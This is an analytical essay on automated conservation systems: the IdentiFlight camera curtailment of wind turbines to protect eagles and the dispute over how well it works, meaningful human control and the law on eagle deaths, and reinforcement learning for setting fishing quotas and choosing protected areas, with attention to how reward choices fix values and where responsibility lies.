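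Scientists still disagree about what causes the outbreaks. Farm runoff may feed the larvae, and overfishing may have removed the predators. Robots address neither cause, but buying them may be sensible while the coral is dying. An agency that does so is still responsible for asking whether the money would save more coral if it went to farmers upstream.

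## Cameras that stop wind turbines to protect eagles

IdentiFlight is a camera system that protects eagles at wind farms by stopping a turbine when an eagle seems likely to fly into the blades. Unlike a Felixer, which does harm when it fires at the wrong animal, IdentiFlight does harm mainly when it fails to act. An eagle may die if the software misses it or reacts too late, while an unnecessary stop loses the owner a little electricity.

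### How IdentiFlight works

Cameras detect a flying object, and software classifies it as an eagle or something else and estimates its speed and course. If the bird appears to be at risk from a turbine, the system signals that turbine to stop or slow down. The industry calls this automated curtailment.

McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, describe the rule for stopping turbines at a wind farm in Wyoming. The rule used two imaginary cylinders, one inside the other, with radii of 150 and 350 metres for nearly all of the study. The system never ordered a stop for a bird outside the outer cylinder. It always ordered one when a bird entered the inner cylinder and the software was at least 90% confident that it was an eagle. For a bird between the two, the software estimated the number of seconds before a collision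 and compared it with a limit, which was 10 seconds at first and 15 from September 2019.

An eagle flying at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres in ten seconds. In that time, a person in a control room would have to notice an alert, look at the picture and decide, and the blades would still need time to slow. So people make their decisions beforehand, when they choose the confidence level, the size of the cylinders and the time limit, and nobody approves individual stops.

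Many of the stops are unnecessary. The system often mistakes other large birds for eagles, and many real eagles would have missed the blades anyway. McClure and colleagues cite their earlier finding that only 29.5% of the birds that were classified as eagles and flew within 150 metres of a turbine entered the space that the blades sweep.

### Did fewer eagles die?

The wind farm, Top of the World, is about 15 kilometres from another called Campbell Hill. Duke Energy operated both but used the cameras only at Top of the World, so Campbell Hill could serve as a control site. If a shortage of prey drove eagles out of the whole area, for example, deaths should fall at both. *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (McClure, Roleck and colleagues, 2021) compared the two sites before and after the cameras were installed, and reported that deaths at Top of the World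 fell by 82% relative to the control site, with an interval of 75% to 89%.

The same group published a revised analysis in 2022 after other researchers suggested improvements. The group left out the year when the cameras were being installed, limited the comparison to one turbine model, of which each site had 66, and added data for 2020. They also estimated the yearly death rate, correcting for carcasses that searchers would have missed.

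| Site and measure | Before (August 2014 to July 2018) | After (August 2019 to December 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the World, carcasses found | 18 | 2 |
| Top of the World, estimated deaths per year | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| Campbell Hill, carcasses found | 7 | 4 |
| Campbell Hill, estimated deaths per year | 1.84 | 3.92 |

To estimate what would have happened without cameras, they assumed that deaths at Top of the World would have changed in the same proportion as deaths at Campbell Hill. With the estimates in the table, the calculation is:

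Expected deaths per year = 4.48 × (3.92 / 1.84) ≈ 9.5

Reduction = 1 − (1.54 / 9.5) ≈ 84%

The published figure of 85% is the median of 1,000 calculations, each using a different set of plausible rates. The interval runs from 12% to 100%. The researchers accept that the 2021 interval was too precise.

The result depends heavily on the control site. If deaths at Campbell Hill had stayed level, the same calculation would give a reduction of about 66%. The apparent rise there is based on four carcasses. Technicians also searched the site less often in the second period, every 56 days instead of every 30, with a break from August to October 2020. The correction for missed carcasses accounts for this but adds uncertainty.

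Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, criticized the 2021 paper on four grounds. It compared a four-year average with a single year, although eagle deaths vary from year to year. It drew a causal conclusion from one treated site. It assumed that the change at the treated site would otherwise have been exactly the same as at the control site, and the size of that change depended on an arbitrary date separating "before" from "after". It also left out 7 of 42 reported deaths without a clear explanation. Their corrected estimate was a 50% reduction in the death rate, with an interval from a 159% increase to an 89% reduction.

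The original team replied in the same journal with *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2023). They say they excluded the seven carcasses because people had found them by chance or outside the search areas. They object that Huso and Dalthorp ignored the control site and demanded more replication than their own recent work provides. They say the reanalysis does support the cameras when the control site and the original dates are put back.

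The reply about the carcasses seems adequate, since a before-and-after comparison needs the same search method throughout. The complaint about replication is harder to answer, because the weakness remains even if other field studies share it. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Huso and Dalthorp agree that automated curtailment has "obvious potential", and the 2022 paper warns that its findings come from one site with limited data after installation. The cameras probably saved some eagles in Wyoming, but the evidence isn't enough to show whether they prevented most of the deaths or only a few.

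### Relying on a safeguard that may not work

An operator could easily have missed this uncertainty. The British Ecological Society's *Research shows IdentiFlight camera technology greatly reduces wind turbine eagle fatalities* announced that the system could reduce deaths by 82%. North American Clean Energy's *Multi-year research provides further confirmation* reported an 85% reduction in the later study and called that study independent verification.

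This matters for the knowledge condition. A manager who bought the cameras early in 2021 could rely on a peer-reviewed paper with a narrow interval, so it would be harsh to say she should have known better. Since August 2023, anyone who looks up the evidence can find the dispute, so a manager who still plans around 82% has a weaker excuse, particularly if her company employs biologists.

A safeguard can be worth using even when its effectiveness is uncertain. BirdGuides' *Smart cameras that pause wind turbines reduce eagle deaths* gives an installation fee of £110,000 and maintenance costs of about £6,000 a year, which a large wind farm might sensibly pay for an even chance of halving eagle deaths. The danger comes when the company uses the safeguard to justify taking more risk. Suppose it wants to build near a nesting cliff, where its turbines would kill ten eagles a year without the cameras.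 If the cameras prevent 82% of deaths, about two eagles will die each year. If they prevent 50%, five will die, and at the low end of the 2022 interval, nearly nine will. A manager who approved the site because of the 82% figure would have ignored a risk she could have read about.

She can also keep paying for carcass searches. A company that stops looking for dead eagles after installing cameras won't find out whether the cameras work.

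### Tracking and tracing

If no one can approve each stop, the people in charge need some other kind of control. Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons had already begun to ask for "meaningful human control" without defining it exactly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that being in the loop isn't enough, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which concerns how an individual makes decisions, to the whole arrangement of people, software and machinery, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

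The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a turbine, this gives two tests:

- If an eagle were about to hit the blades, the system would stop the turbine.
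- If no eagle were in danger, the system would leave the turbine running.

Both have to hold across a wide range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. An eagle classifier could have a similar flaw if most of its eagle pictures showed birds against a clear sky, and its operators might not discover this until the weather changed. Since no such system is perfect, someone also has to decide how reliable it must be.

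IdentiFlight sometimes passes the first test, though nobody knows how often, and it regularly fails the second. It does better at responding to human reasons. If biologists found that golden eagles were declining and the company wanted to be more cautious, an engineer could widen the cylinders and the turbines would stop more often. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of those of the technician on duty.

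They also disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who say a person must make a decision shortly before each attack. Like Himmelreich, they think earlier decisions can give people enough control. The turbine example supports this view, because the eagle would die while the system waited for a human decision. They add that people can improve tracking by changing the surroundings as well as the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane. A wind company could build turbines away from nests or clear the carrion that attracts eagles.

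Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. The word "tracing" comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

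Tracing fails if one person understands the system's limits and a different person accepts responsibility for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Something similar could easily happen at a wind farm. The camera company's engineers know how often the classifier misses an eagle but consider dead eagles the wind company's problem, while the site manager accepts responsibility for the eagles but believes the 82% figure. This responsibility gap is more plausible than the one in the argument about unpredictable learning machines, and it is easier to close, since the engineers could tell the manager what they know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them meet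 their obligations, and that designers have a duty to make such checks feasible.

### Four properties for designers

An engineer can't do much with an instruction to track moral reasons. To help, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists four properties that a system should have.

One is a "moral operational design domain", an explicit statement of the situations in which the system can work and those in which it should. For the cameras, this would list the species to protect, the sites and weather in which the cameras have been tested, and what should happen outside those limits. A company that bought the system to protect kites in another country would be using it outside any domain that the Wyoming study supports.

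People and software also need to represent the task and each other's limits in compatible ways. The software represents an eagle as an object with a confidence score and a time to collision. If the manager thinks of it as a device that keeps eagles safe, she won't expect it to ignore a bird with a confidence score of 85%.

The third property is about power, because nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A technician with an emergency stop button has the authority to halt a turbine but can rarely do it in time with ten seconds' warning, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for a particular eagle's death. The person who sets the time limit has weeks to think about it. If the contract lets only the camera company change the settings, the company takes on some of the responsibility too.

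Finally, explicit links should connect what the machine does to what people decided. People should know when they make a choice that they are responsible for its effects, and an investigator should be able to trace an effect back to the choice. The Wyoming study provides some of this information. It gives the dates on which the inner cylinder shrank and the time limit rose, but it doesn't report who made these changes or why. A company investigating an eagle's death would need to know both, and would also need a log of whether the cameras had detected the bird.

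### Objections

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that nobody can measure it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report that critics have also called it ill-defined, detached from how people operate machines, and lacking in concrete guidance for designers. Their four properties address only part of the complaint, because each is a matter of degree and they do not establish how much control is enough in a given setting.

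A company can easily count unnecessary turbine stops by reviewing the cameras' pictures. Missed eagles are much harder to count, because the cameras may have no record of them and there are few carcasses. At Top of the World, searchers found two dead eagles in nearly 17 months after the cameras were fully in use. Even if the cameras had been much worse at tracking eagles, luck could have kept the number that low.

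It can also be difficult to decide whose reasons are relevant. A conservation group may want a stop for every eagle within sight. The owner wants to sell electricity, and a neighbour who worries about the climate may want that too. All three could agree on every fact about the cameras and still disagree about whether the system tracks the right reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in current accounts of the concept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that their tracking condition includes a moral judgement. They could fairly reply that no definition of control can settle how much an eagle matters. Even so, a company's claim to have meaningful human control is not very informative unless the company says whose reasons the system tracks.

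The tracing condition may also be too easy to meet, since it requires only one person with the right understanding. That person could be a junior engineer whom nobody consults. Requiring responsibility to match authority helps, because it would rule her out unless she could change something.

Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. A manager who understands the system perfectly and narrows the cylinders to sell more power still has the turbines under control. The eagles are worse off, but the manager is clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can misuse such control, and give the example of a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack.

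### The price of an eagle in a setting

Any rule for stopping a turbine involves a judgement about how much electricity to give up for an eagle. An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose that each stop costs 50 dollars in lost electricity and that the software estimates the chance *p* that a bird will be struck if the turbine keeps running. Let *V* be the value, in dollars, of saving one eagle. If a stop always prevents the strike, it is worth making when:

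*p* × *V* > 50

Now suppose someone programs the system to stop the turbine whenever *p* exceeds 0.001, or one in a thousand. At exactly that chance, the benefit and the cost must be equal, so:

*V* = 50 / 0.001 = 50,000 dollars

The company will therefore give up at most 50,000 dollars' worth of electricity to save one eagle. If it raised the threshold to 0.002, the implied value of an eagle would fall to 25,000 dollars. At 0.0001, it would be 500,000 dollars.

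These estimates rest on assumptions that may be false. If a stop prevents only half of the strikes, because the blades don't always slow in time, then a threshold of 0.001 implies that an eagle is worth 100,000 dollars. The cost of stopping also changes with the wind and the price of power. On a windy evening when a stop costs 200 dollars, the same threshold implies that an eagle is worth 200,000 dollars, four times as much as when a stop costs 50. A fixed threshold therefore values eagles more when electricity is expensive, which probably nobody intends and which is hard to justify.

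The Wyoming rule doesn't include the chance of a strike or a price, so the value it implies for an eagle is harder to find. One could work it out by estimating how often a bird that only just triggers a stop would otherwise have died. Even without that estimate, it is clear that the implied value fell in August 2018, when the inner cylinder shrank and there were fewer automatic stops, and that it rose when the time limit went from 10 to 15 seconds.

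Nobody making these choices may have thought of them this way. An engineer might choose 15 seconds because the blades need about that long to slow, a biologist might suggest a radius from studies of eagle flight, and a manager might accept the supplier's defaults. The 50,000 dollars would then result from several people's work without any of them having decided on it, much as the objective given to a learning system can contain a policy that no official adopted.

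Not knowing the exact figure doesn't excuse everyone involved. A manager can know without it that a shorter time limit saves electricity but kills more eagles. If she has the authority to change the limit, she should have asked roughly how much electricity it saved for each additional eagle killed. The engineer who was asked only how fast the blades slow has a better excuse. A company could prevent the problem by having a named person approve the implied value of an eagle along with the setting, and by reviewing that value when the eagle population or the price of power changes.

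*A wind operator with 154 farms in the United States* (Brown, 2026) describes a 2022 plea deal in which a company admitted that 150 eagles had died at 50 of its wind farms, 136 of them struck by a blade. The deal charged the company 29,623 dollars for each eagle its turbines killed over the next five years. If a company weighed only that charge against a cost of 50 dollars per stop, it would set the threshold for stopping at a risk of about 0.0017 and let the turbines run at a risk of 0.0015. People who think an eagle is worth more than the charge would have to persuade the company to set a lower threshold or a regulator to require one.

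### Who is legally answerable for a dead eagle

US prosecutions over eagles killed by turbines have been against wind companies. A company's liability depends on which statute the government uses, whether the company has a permit, and partly on what its managers knew.

National Law Review's *What to Watch for in 2026* (2026) outlines the law on eagle deaths at wind farms. The main statute, the Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act (Eagle Act), makes it a crime to "take" an eagle, which includes killing one, "knowingly, or with wanton disregard for the consequences of his act". It also allows civil penalties without proof of that state of mind. Earlier prosecutions of wind companies relied on the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, under which a company could be guilty without any fault. The Trump administration reads that law as not covering accidental deaths, so new cases would presumably come under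 the Eagle Act.

A company can get a permit for incidental take, which is the unintentional killing of eagles during lawful activity. It doesn't need the permit to build or run a wind farm, but having one means it isn't liable under the Eagle Act for eagle deaths within the permit's limits, even if a manager carelessly chose a bad setting.

The Fish and Wildlife Service issued no eagle permits to wind farms between early January 2025 and mid-January 2026, then issued 34 in two weeks after industry groups had sued. In August 2025, while it was issuing none, the Interior Department told the Service to refer violations of the Eagle Act for possible penalties. Companies in the lawsuit said some of them had asked for permits, learned that the Service wasn't processing applications, and then received enforcement letters because they had no permit. If that is right, the government was holding companies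 responsible for lacking permits that it had stopped them from getting. A federal court struck down the wider freeze on wind approvals in December 2025, and the California Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Bonta* reports that the administration later dropped its appeal.

In a case against a company without a permit, installing the cameras and keeping them running is evidence against wanton disregard. But the logs could hurt the company's defense if they show that managers knew the system was missing eagles, or that someone switched it off on an evening when power prices were high. It is less clear whether a company kills "knowingly" when it expects a few deaths a year but can't say which eagles will die. The Eagle Act doesn't require anyone to oversee the cameras, whereas EU law requires oversight of some AI systems.

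Federal officials recently narrowed their reading of a related law, the Endangered Species Act, which also prohibits the "take" of animals. National Law Review's *Repeal of the “Harm” Definition and New Service Memos* describes memos of 14 September 2026 under which take occurs only when an activity is purposefully directed at particular animals. The memos don't change the Eagle Act, but if officials came to read it the same way, a wind company might have no federal liability for an eagle that flew into its blades, whatever its managers knew about the cameras.

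## Fishing quotas set by machine learning

The settings on the Wyoming cameras implied a value for an eagle that perhaps nobody had chosen. In reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score, so somebody has to write such values down. Researchers have proposed using reinforcement learning to set fishing quotas, the limits on what a fleet may catch in a year. The program would work out its own rule for setting the quota, so Matthias's worry about learning machines seems to apply to it more than to the Felixer.

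### Learning to fish in a simulation

Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained a program on a simulated fishery. Each simulated year has four steps:

1. The program observes the "state", which is the size of the fish stock.
2. It chooses an "action", which is a quota.
3. The simulation works out the catch and the next year's stock, with some random variation.
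4. The program receives a "reward" equal to the catch.

Its aim is the largest total catch over the whole run, with later catches counting for less. If *h*₀ is the catch in the first year, *h*₁ the catch in the second and so on, the program tries to maximise the average value of:

*h*₀ + γ*h*₁ + γ²*h*₂ + γ³*h*₃ + …

The researchers choose the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a tonne caught 14 years from now counts for about half as much as a tonne caught today. Catching all the fish in the first year therefore scores badly, as long as γ is high and the run is long.

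The program's policy, its rule for turning a stock into a quota, is a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, the program tries out quotas and adjusts the numbers so that choices with high rewards become more likely. This can take thousands to millions of steps. The program is not given the equation for how the fish breed, which a person wrote into the simulation. The numbers stay fixed when the researchers test the finished policy.

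Mathematicians already know the best rule for a fishery this simple, which is to leave a fixed amount of fish in the water, catch everything above that amount, and catch nothing when the stock is below it. The learned policy came close. It stopped all fishing when the stock was below that amount and left slightly more fish than necessary when the stock was above it. Over 100 simulated runs, its total reward was indistinguishable from that of the best rule. It differed most from the best rule at very large stocks, which it had little training on because the simulation rarely produced them. In this case the error was on the side of caution, but in other cases it might not be.

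The researchers then gave the policy the stock estimates for Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell sharply and catches declined only slowly. The policy would have set much lower quotas and eventually closed the fishery. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues say they can't know whether the hake would have recovered. The textbook rule would also close a fishery whose stock fell below the target, so the example is better evidence of how people managed the hake than of the benefits of machine learning.

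### Comparison with ordinary rules

The 2021 paper compared its fishing policy only with the mathematical optimum. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, compared learned policies with rules that managers might use in practice. Their simulation of walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta's lakes tracks 20 age groups. In about one year in 40, the number of young fish jumps to 10 to 30 times the usual level.

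The simplest rule the researchers tested takes the same share of the fish every year, about 13% when the aim is the largest catch. Canada's precautionary rule allows no fishing when the stock is below one reference level, raises the fishing rate gradually as the stock grows to a second level, and holds the rate constant above that. They tried the precautionary rule with both standard and computer-tuned settings. They also trained two neural networks, one that received only the estimated weight of the stock and another that also received the average weight of a fish. They ran each rule through 500 simulations of 1,000 years, under three definitions of success.

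| Rule | Largest total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Precautionary rule, standard settings | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule, tuned settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, stock only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, stock and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The scores are comparable only within a column. For the first two aims, machine learning was not meaningfully better than a well-tuned conventional rule. When only large, old fish counted, the network given the fish's average weight did about 30% better than anything else. Its policy was to stop fishing while a big generation of young fish grew, take up to three-quarters of the catchable fish in a year, and then stop fishing again. The trophy reward counts large fish and gives no credit for regular fishing, so closing a lake for years at a time does not lower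 the score, though anglers and the people who rent them boats might object.

### Has any fishery used it?

Setting fishing quotas by reinforcement learning was a proposal in 2021, and no fishery authority appears to have adopted it by October 2026. Chapman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the use of reinforcement learning in environmental decisions was "primarily a proposed, rather than implemented, idea". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats the fishery as a simulated test problem. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues report that managers in Alberta set catch limits from indicators they collect in autumn netting surveys.

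Fisheries do use simpler automatic rules. ICCAT, the international commission that manages Atlantic tuna, has had a "management procedure" for bluefin since 2022, a formula agreed in advance that turns survey data into a quota. It has also tried AI for monitoring. In one pilot, it tested software that counts and measures bluefin in video recordings of fish being moved into cages. The people who apply the quota can check the software's count by counting the fish in the recording themselves.

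### A fixed quota and a threshold

A small example shows how much depends on decisions that people make before any training starts. Suppose a sea can support at most 100,000 tonnes of a fish. A common model, logistic growth, gives the yearly growth of a stock of *B* tonnes as:

Growth = *r* × *B* × (1 − *B* / 100,000)

The growth rate *r* describes how fast the fish multiply when they have plenty of room. Growth is highest at half the maximum stock, whatever *r* is. The scientists believe *r* is 0.4, so at 50,000 tonnes they expect growth of 0.4 × 50,000 × 0.5 = 10,000 tonnes a year.

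A developer could have the program select one tonnage for every year, perhaps because fish processors prefer a predictable supply, and it would select 10,000. Or the developer could have it select a stock level above which boats may fish, and it would select 50,000. In a simulation with no good or bad years, the two designs earn the same reward.

Now suppose *r* is really 0.3. Growth at 50,000 tonnes is only 7,500 tonnes a year, and it is lower at every other stock size, so a fleet that takes 10,000 tonnes a year must eventually run out of fish. The threshold rule takes only the stock above 50,000 tonnes, so its annual catch is now 7,500 tonnes.

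| End of year | Stock under fixed quota | Total catch under fixed quota | Stock under threshold rule | Total catch under threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47,500 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 36,900 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 37,500 |
| 10 | 18,200 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| 13 | 0 | 127,700 | 50,000 | 97,500 |
| 20 | 0 | 127,700 | 50,000 | 150,000 |

Both designs relied on the same mistaken assumption about the fish, and more training in the same simulation would not have helped. The person who decided which actions the program could take determined whether the stock survived.

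A fixed quota can be safe if it is low enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* includes, as a cautious baseline, a constant catch of half the sustainable maximum. Here that would be 5,000 tonnes, and even with *r* at 0.3 the stock would rise to about 79,000 tonnes. The fleet would give up 2,500 tonnes a year to protect against a bad estimate. A developer who had included bad years in the simulation would also have found that, with a fixed quota of 10,000 tonnes, a single bad year would start the decline.

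The length of the simulated run also matters. For the first 17 years, the fleet's cumulative catch is higher under the fixed quota than under the threshold rule. A program that could set any quota, and that trained on ten-year runs with no reward for fish left at the end, would learn to let the fleet catch all the remaining fish in year ten. Presumably nobody would want that, but anyone who understood the reward could predict it.

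Officials would share responsibility for the collapse with the developer. With survey errors of around 10%, as assumed in the walleye study, an official could easily miss the stock's drop from 50,000 to 47,500 tonnes in the first year. By year five the stock is down by a quarter, and an official who signs the same quota again knows most of what they would need to know to be blamed. Fishery managers get a new survey and make a new decision every year, so they would struggle to plead ignorance for long. To be responsible, they also need the authority to change the quota, which they would lack if the system let them choose only among fixed tonnages for the next decade.

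### Who gets to define the fishery

Chapman and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning moves power to the people who define the states, actions and rewards. Three of the four also wrote the 2021 fishery paper, so they are criticising a technique they have helped to promote. They adapt a scheme from the political theorist Steven Lukes and distinguish three kinds of power:

- Decision-making power lies with whoever chooses the reward, for example by counting the total catch and ignoring how steady it is.
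- Agenda-setting power lies with whoever determines what kinds of reward and simulation anyone considers.
- "World-making" power lies with whoever shapes what people take for granted. If the state is a single number for the stock, then seals, other fish and the crews of small boats are not part of the problem.

They suggest other ways to model the same fishery. The model's state could include the wider ecosystem, and its action could be to close certain waters at certain times instead of setting a quota. Either change would produce a different policy, which would affect the sea differently over time.

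Any model leaves things out, as they acknowledge, and powerful groups have always had more say in what is left out. They think reinforcement learning is different for two reasons. First, a reinforcement learning system needs a list of actions a government might take, which a climate projection doesn't, so its designers end up writing the policy options. Second, people can't easily question the result, because it is hard to find out which features of the environment's state led to a decision or what the system would have decided in other circumstances. If a technology company owns the system, it may determine which options elected officials can choose from, even if the officials make the final decision.

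The first reason seems right, and the fixed quota is an example of it. The second depends on the size of the problem. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues noticed that their policy was too cautious because they could draw all of it as one curve on a graph, with stock along the bottom and quota up the side. The walleye researchers drew a similar graph for two inputs by adding colour. An official could read either graph in a minute. Nobody could draw such a graph for fifty inputs, although a patient official could still enter invented stocks and see what quotas came out.

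### Could the developer say that nobody foresaw it?

Chapman and colleagues also worry that negligence law may not hold developers responsible. Someone who sues a developer has to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. This is already difficult in environmental cases, as attempts to hold oil companies liable for climate change have shown. With deep reinforcement learning, the developer could argue that the program learned its policy by interacting with its environment and that outside forces caused a collapse. A court might then decide that the harm was unforeseeable.

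This argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning once in use. The fishery policies learned only in simulations that the developers had written or chosen, so the "outside" influences were the developers' own work. Negligence also tends to depend on whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, rather than exactly how it would happen. Stock collapse from too high a quota is about the most foreseeable harm in fishery management. A developer might have a better case if the policy failed because of something new, such as a disease that no model included, but an official who used an ordinary formula would have the same excuse.

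The system's opacity could still make negligence hard to prove in court. A claimant would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and she would need the simulation, the reward function and the training records to do so. If the company keeps these secret, she may lose even though the harm was foreseeable. Product liability is a separate matter, since it does not always require proof of carelessness.

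### Three remedies

To prevent these problems, Chapman and colleagues recommend participation, openness and clearer lines of accountability.

They use "participation" to mean interviews, surveys, focus groups and mapping exercises with the people who depend on the resource, as well as audits by those people. This addresses the choice of reward and actions most directly. A skipper who heard that the program could choose only one tonnage for every year might well have asked what would happen after a bad spawning season. ICCAT did something similar for bluefin. According to its *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE*, the work began in 2013, and from 2019 the scientists consulted one of the commission's panels about what the rule should achieve. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues say that choosing measures of success usually involves the people affected, but that this was outside the scope of their study.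 Participation may not bring the fleet and the conservationists any closer to agreement, and someone then still has to choose the reward.

Openness means public data and code, and records of how the developers trained and adjusted the system. Both fishery papers come with open code. Training the walleye networks took less than two hours on a commercial graphics processor, although Chapman and colleagues fear that training costs too much for outsiders to repeat. A fishing association could hire a student to retrain a network with a different reward and bring the result to a public meeting. That would be a better check than reading the code, which doesn't show why the network produced a particular quota.

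Their advice is vaguest on accountability. They suggest working with environmental lawyers and borrowing methods for auditing algorithms, but they don't say who should answer for what. As with the turbine settings, one named person could approve the reward and the permitted actions, and another could have the power to suspend the rule. ICCAT's procedure for North Atlantic albacore includes a similar safeguard. ICCAT says its scientific committee checks every year for "exceptional circumstances", so somebody is responsible for noticing when the assumptions behind the formula no longer hold. In the example above, such a check could have stopped the fixed quota by about year five.

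### Danaher's case for delegating

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, whereas almost everyone else in this debate treats them as bad, if they exist at all. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which values conflict and whoever decides must sacrifice something that matters. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she has failed the patient who dies.

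He says people cope with such choices in three ways. They may persuade themselves that nothing was lost, which depends on self-deception. They may accept responsibility, which shows good character but exposes them to guilt and to unfair blame from people who would have chosen differently. Or they may hand the choice to somebody else, who then carries the burden. A machine can take over the choice without suffering, but people get this relief only if they don't look for a human to blame afterwards, so they have to accept the gap in responsibility.

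Danaher limits the claim to tragic choices where there is confidence that the system is reliable and takes account of the conflicting values. He also accepts that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

A fishery closure can be a tragic choice. Suppose that in the example, with *r* at 0.3, the stock has fallen to 40,000 tonnes. The threshold rule closes the fishery for a year, allows 4,676 tonnes in the second year and 7,500 in each of the next three. The alternative is to let the fleet catch 5,000 tonnes every year, which keeps the crews working but leaves the stock lower, and more exposed to a bad year, until the fifth year. If the reward is the total catch over five years, the closure wins:

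Closure: 0 + 4,676 + 7,500 + 7,500 + 7,500 = 27,176

Steady fishing: 5 × 5,000 = 25,000

The walleye researchers' reward for steady catches raises each year's catch to the power of 0.6. A fleet's first few thousand tonnes then count for more than the same amount on top of a good catch. With that reward, the order changes:

Closure: 0 + 4,676^0.6 + 3 × 7,500^0.6 ≈ 793

Steady fishing: 5 × 5,000^0.6 ≈ 829

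Whether the crews lose a year's income depends on the exponent, which a person chose. This is a serious problem for Danaher's argument in this case. He compares delegation to two farmers who disagree over a field and ask an arbitrator to divide it. The arbitrator hears both sides and weighs their claims, but the quota program only maximises a score. Whoever set the exponent had already made the tragic choice by weighing the crews' income against the total catch, in a form that the crews are less likely to notice.

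Danaher discusses a similar objection from Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that people who delegate a decision keep their responsibility for its results. If hospital managers let a machine divide up their budget, they are as responsible for the outcome as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is at some distance from the tragic choice and can itself be blameless. He adds that it would often be unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, with or without a machine. The point about distance is weak when the person who delegates also writes the reward.

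Danaher also concedes that programming a choice can make a trade-off more explicit and so add to the burden. He answers that designers could build systems that balance values without showing how, and that this opacity may sometimes be a benefit. But reinforcement learning needs a reward, so the exponent is written down somewhere. Hiding it would keep the crews from objecting but wouldn't make the person who set it any less responsible. Hiding it would also be close to what Rubel and colleagues call "agency laundering", in which people obscure their part in a decision by passing it through a machine. Danaher recognises the danger and wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, but an open discussion of this reward would have to include the exponent.

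The second half of the 2021 paper has a better example. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained a program to protect an ecosystem that was drifting towards collapse, with a reward that weighed the benefits of a healthy ecosystem against the cost of conservation work. The learned policy called for heavy spending near the tipping point, but none once the ecosystem was almost gone. Three of 100 simulated ecosystems ended that way. Nobody had instructed the program to abandon them, but the researchers discovered that it would by plotting the policy. An official who adopted the policy after seeing the plot would be agreeing to abandon some ecosystems.

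Danaher is right that blame can be excessive. If the agency had debated the exponent with the crews in public and taken care over the survey, it would be unfair to hound an official because a cannery closed, though she would still owe the cannery workers an explanation. Danaher also suggests social insurance funds that compensate people without finding anyone at fault. A fund that paid crews during a closed year would probably help them more than blaming the official, and it would make the choice less tragic.

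### Choosing protected areas

CAPTAIN, a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose which areas to protect, is a good test of how much the reward matters. In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) trained it in simulated landscapes with growing human disturbance and a changing climate. The program receives survey data and spends a limited budget on protecting blocks of land one at a time.

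The researchers trained versions of CAPTAIN with different rewards and compared each with choosing blocks at random, over 250 simulations. With a reward for species that survived, CAPTAIN protected 26% more species than random choice did. With a reward for the commercial value of the surviving species, such as the price of their timber, it reduced species losses by only 10.9%. With a reward for the area protected, it bought the cheapest land and protected 27.6% more land than random choice did, but on average 13.6% more species died out. Those losses varied so much between simulations that the difference from random choice was not statistically significant, but protecting more land showed no benefit for species.

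An official could easily choose the area reward in good faith, because international biodiversity targets have long counted protected area. The program would then do what she asked. But Silvestro and colleagues warned against that choice in 2022, so she could hardly claim she didn't know about the problem.

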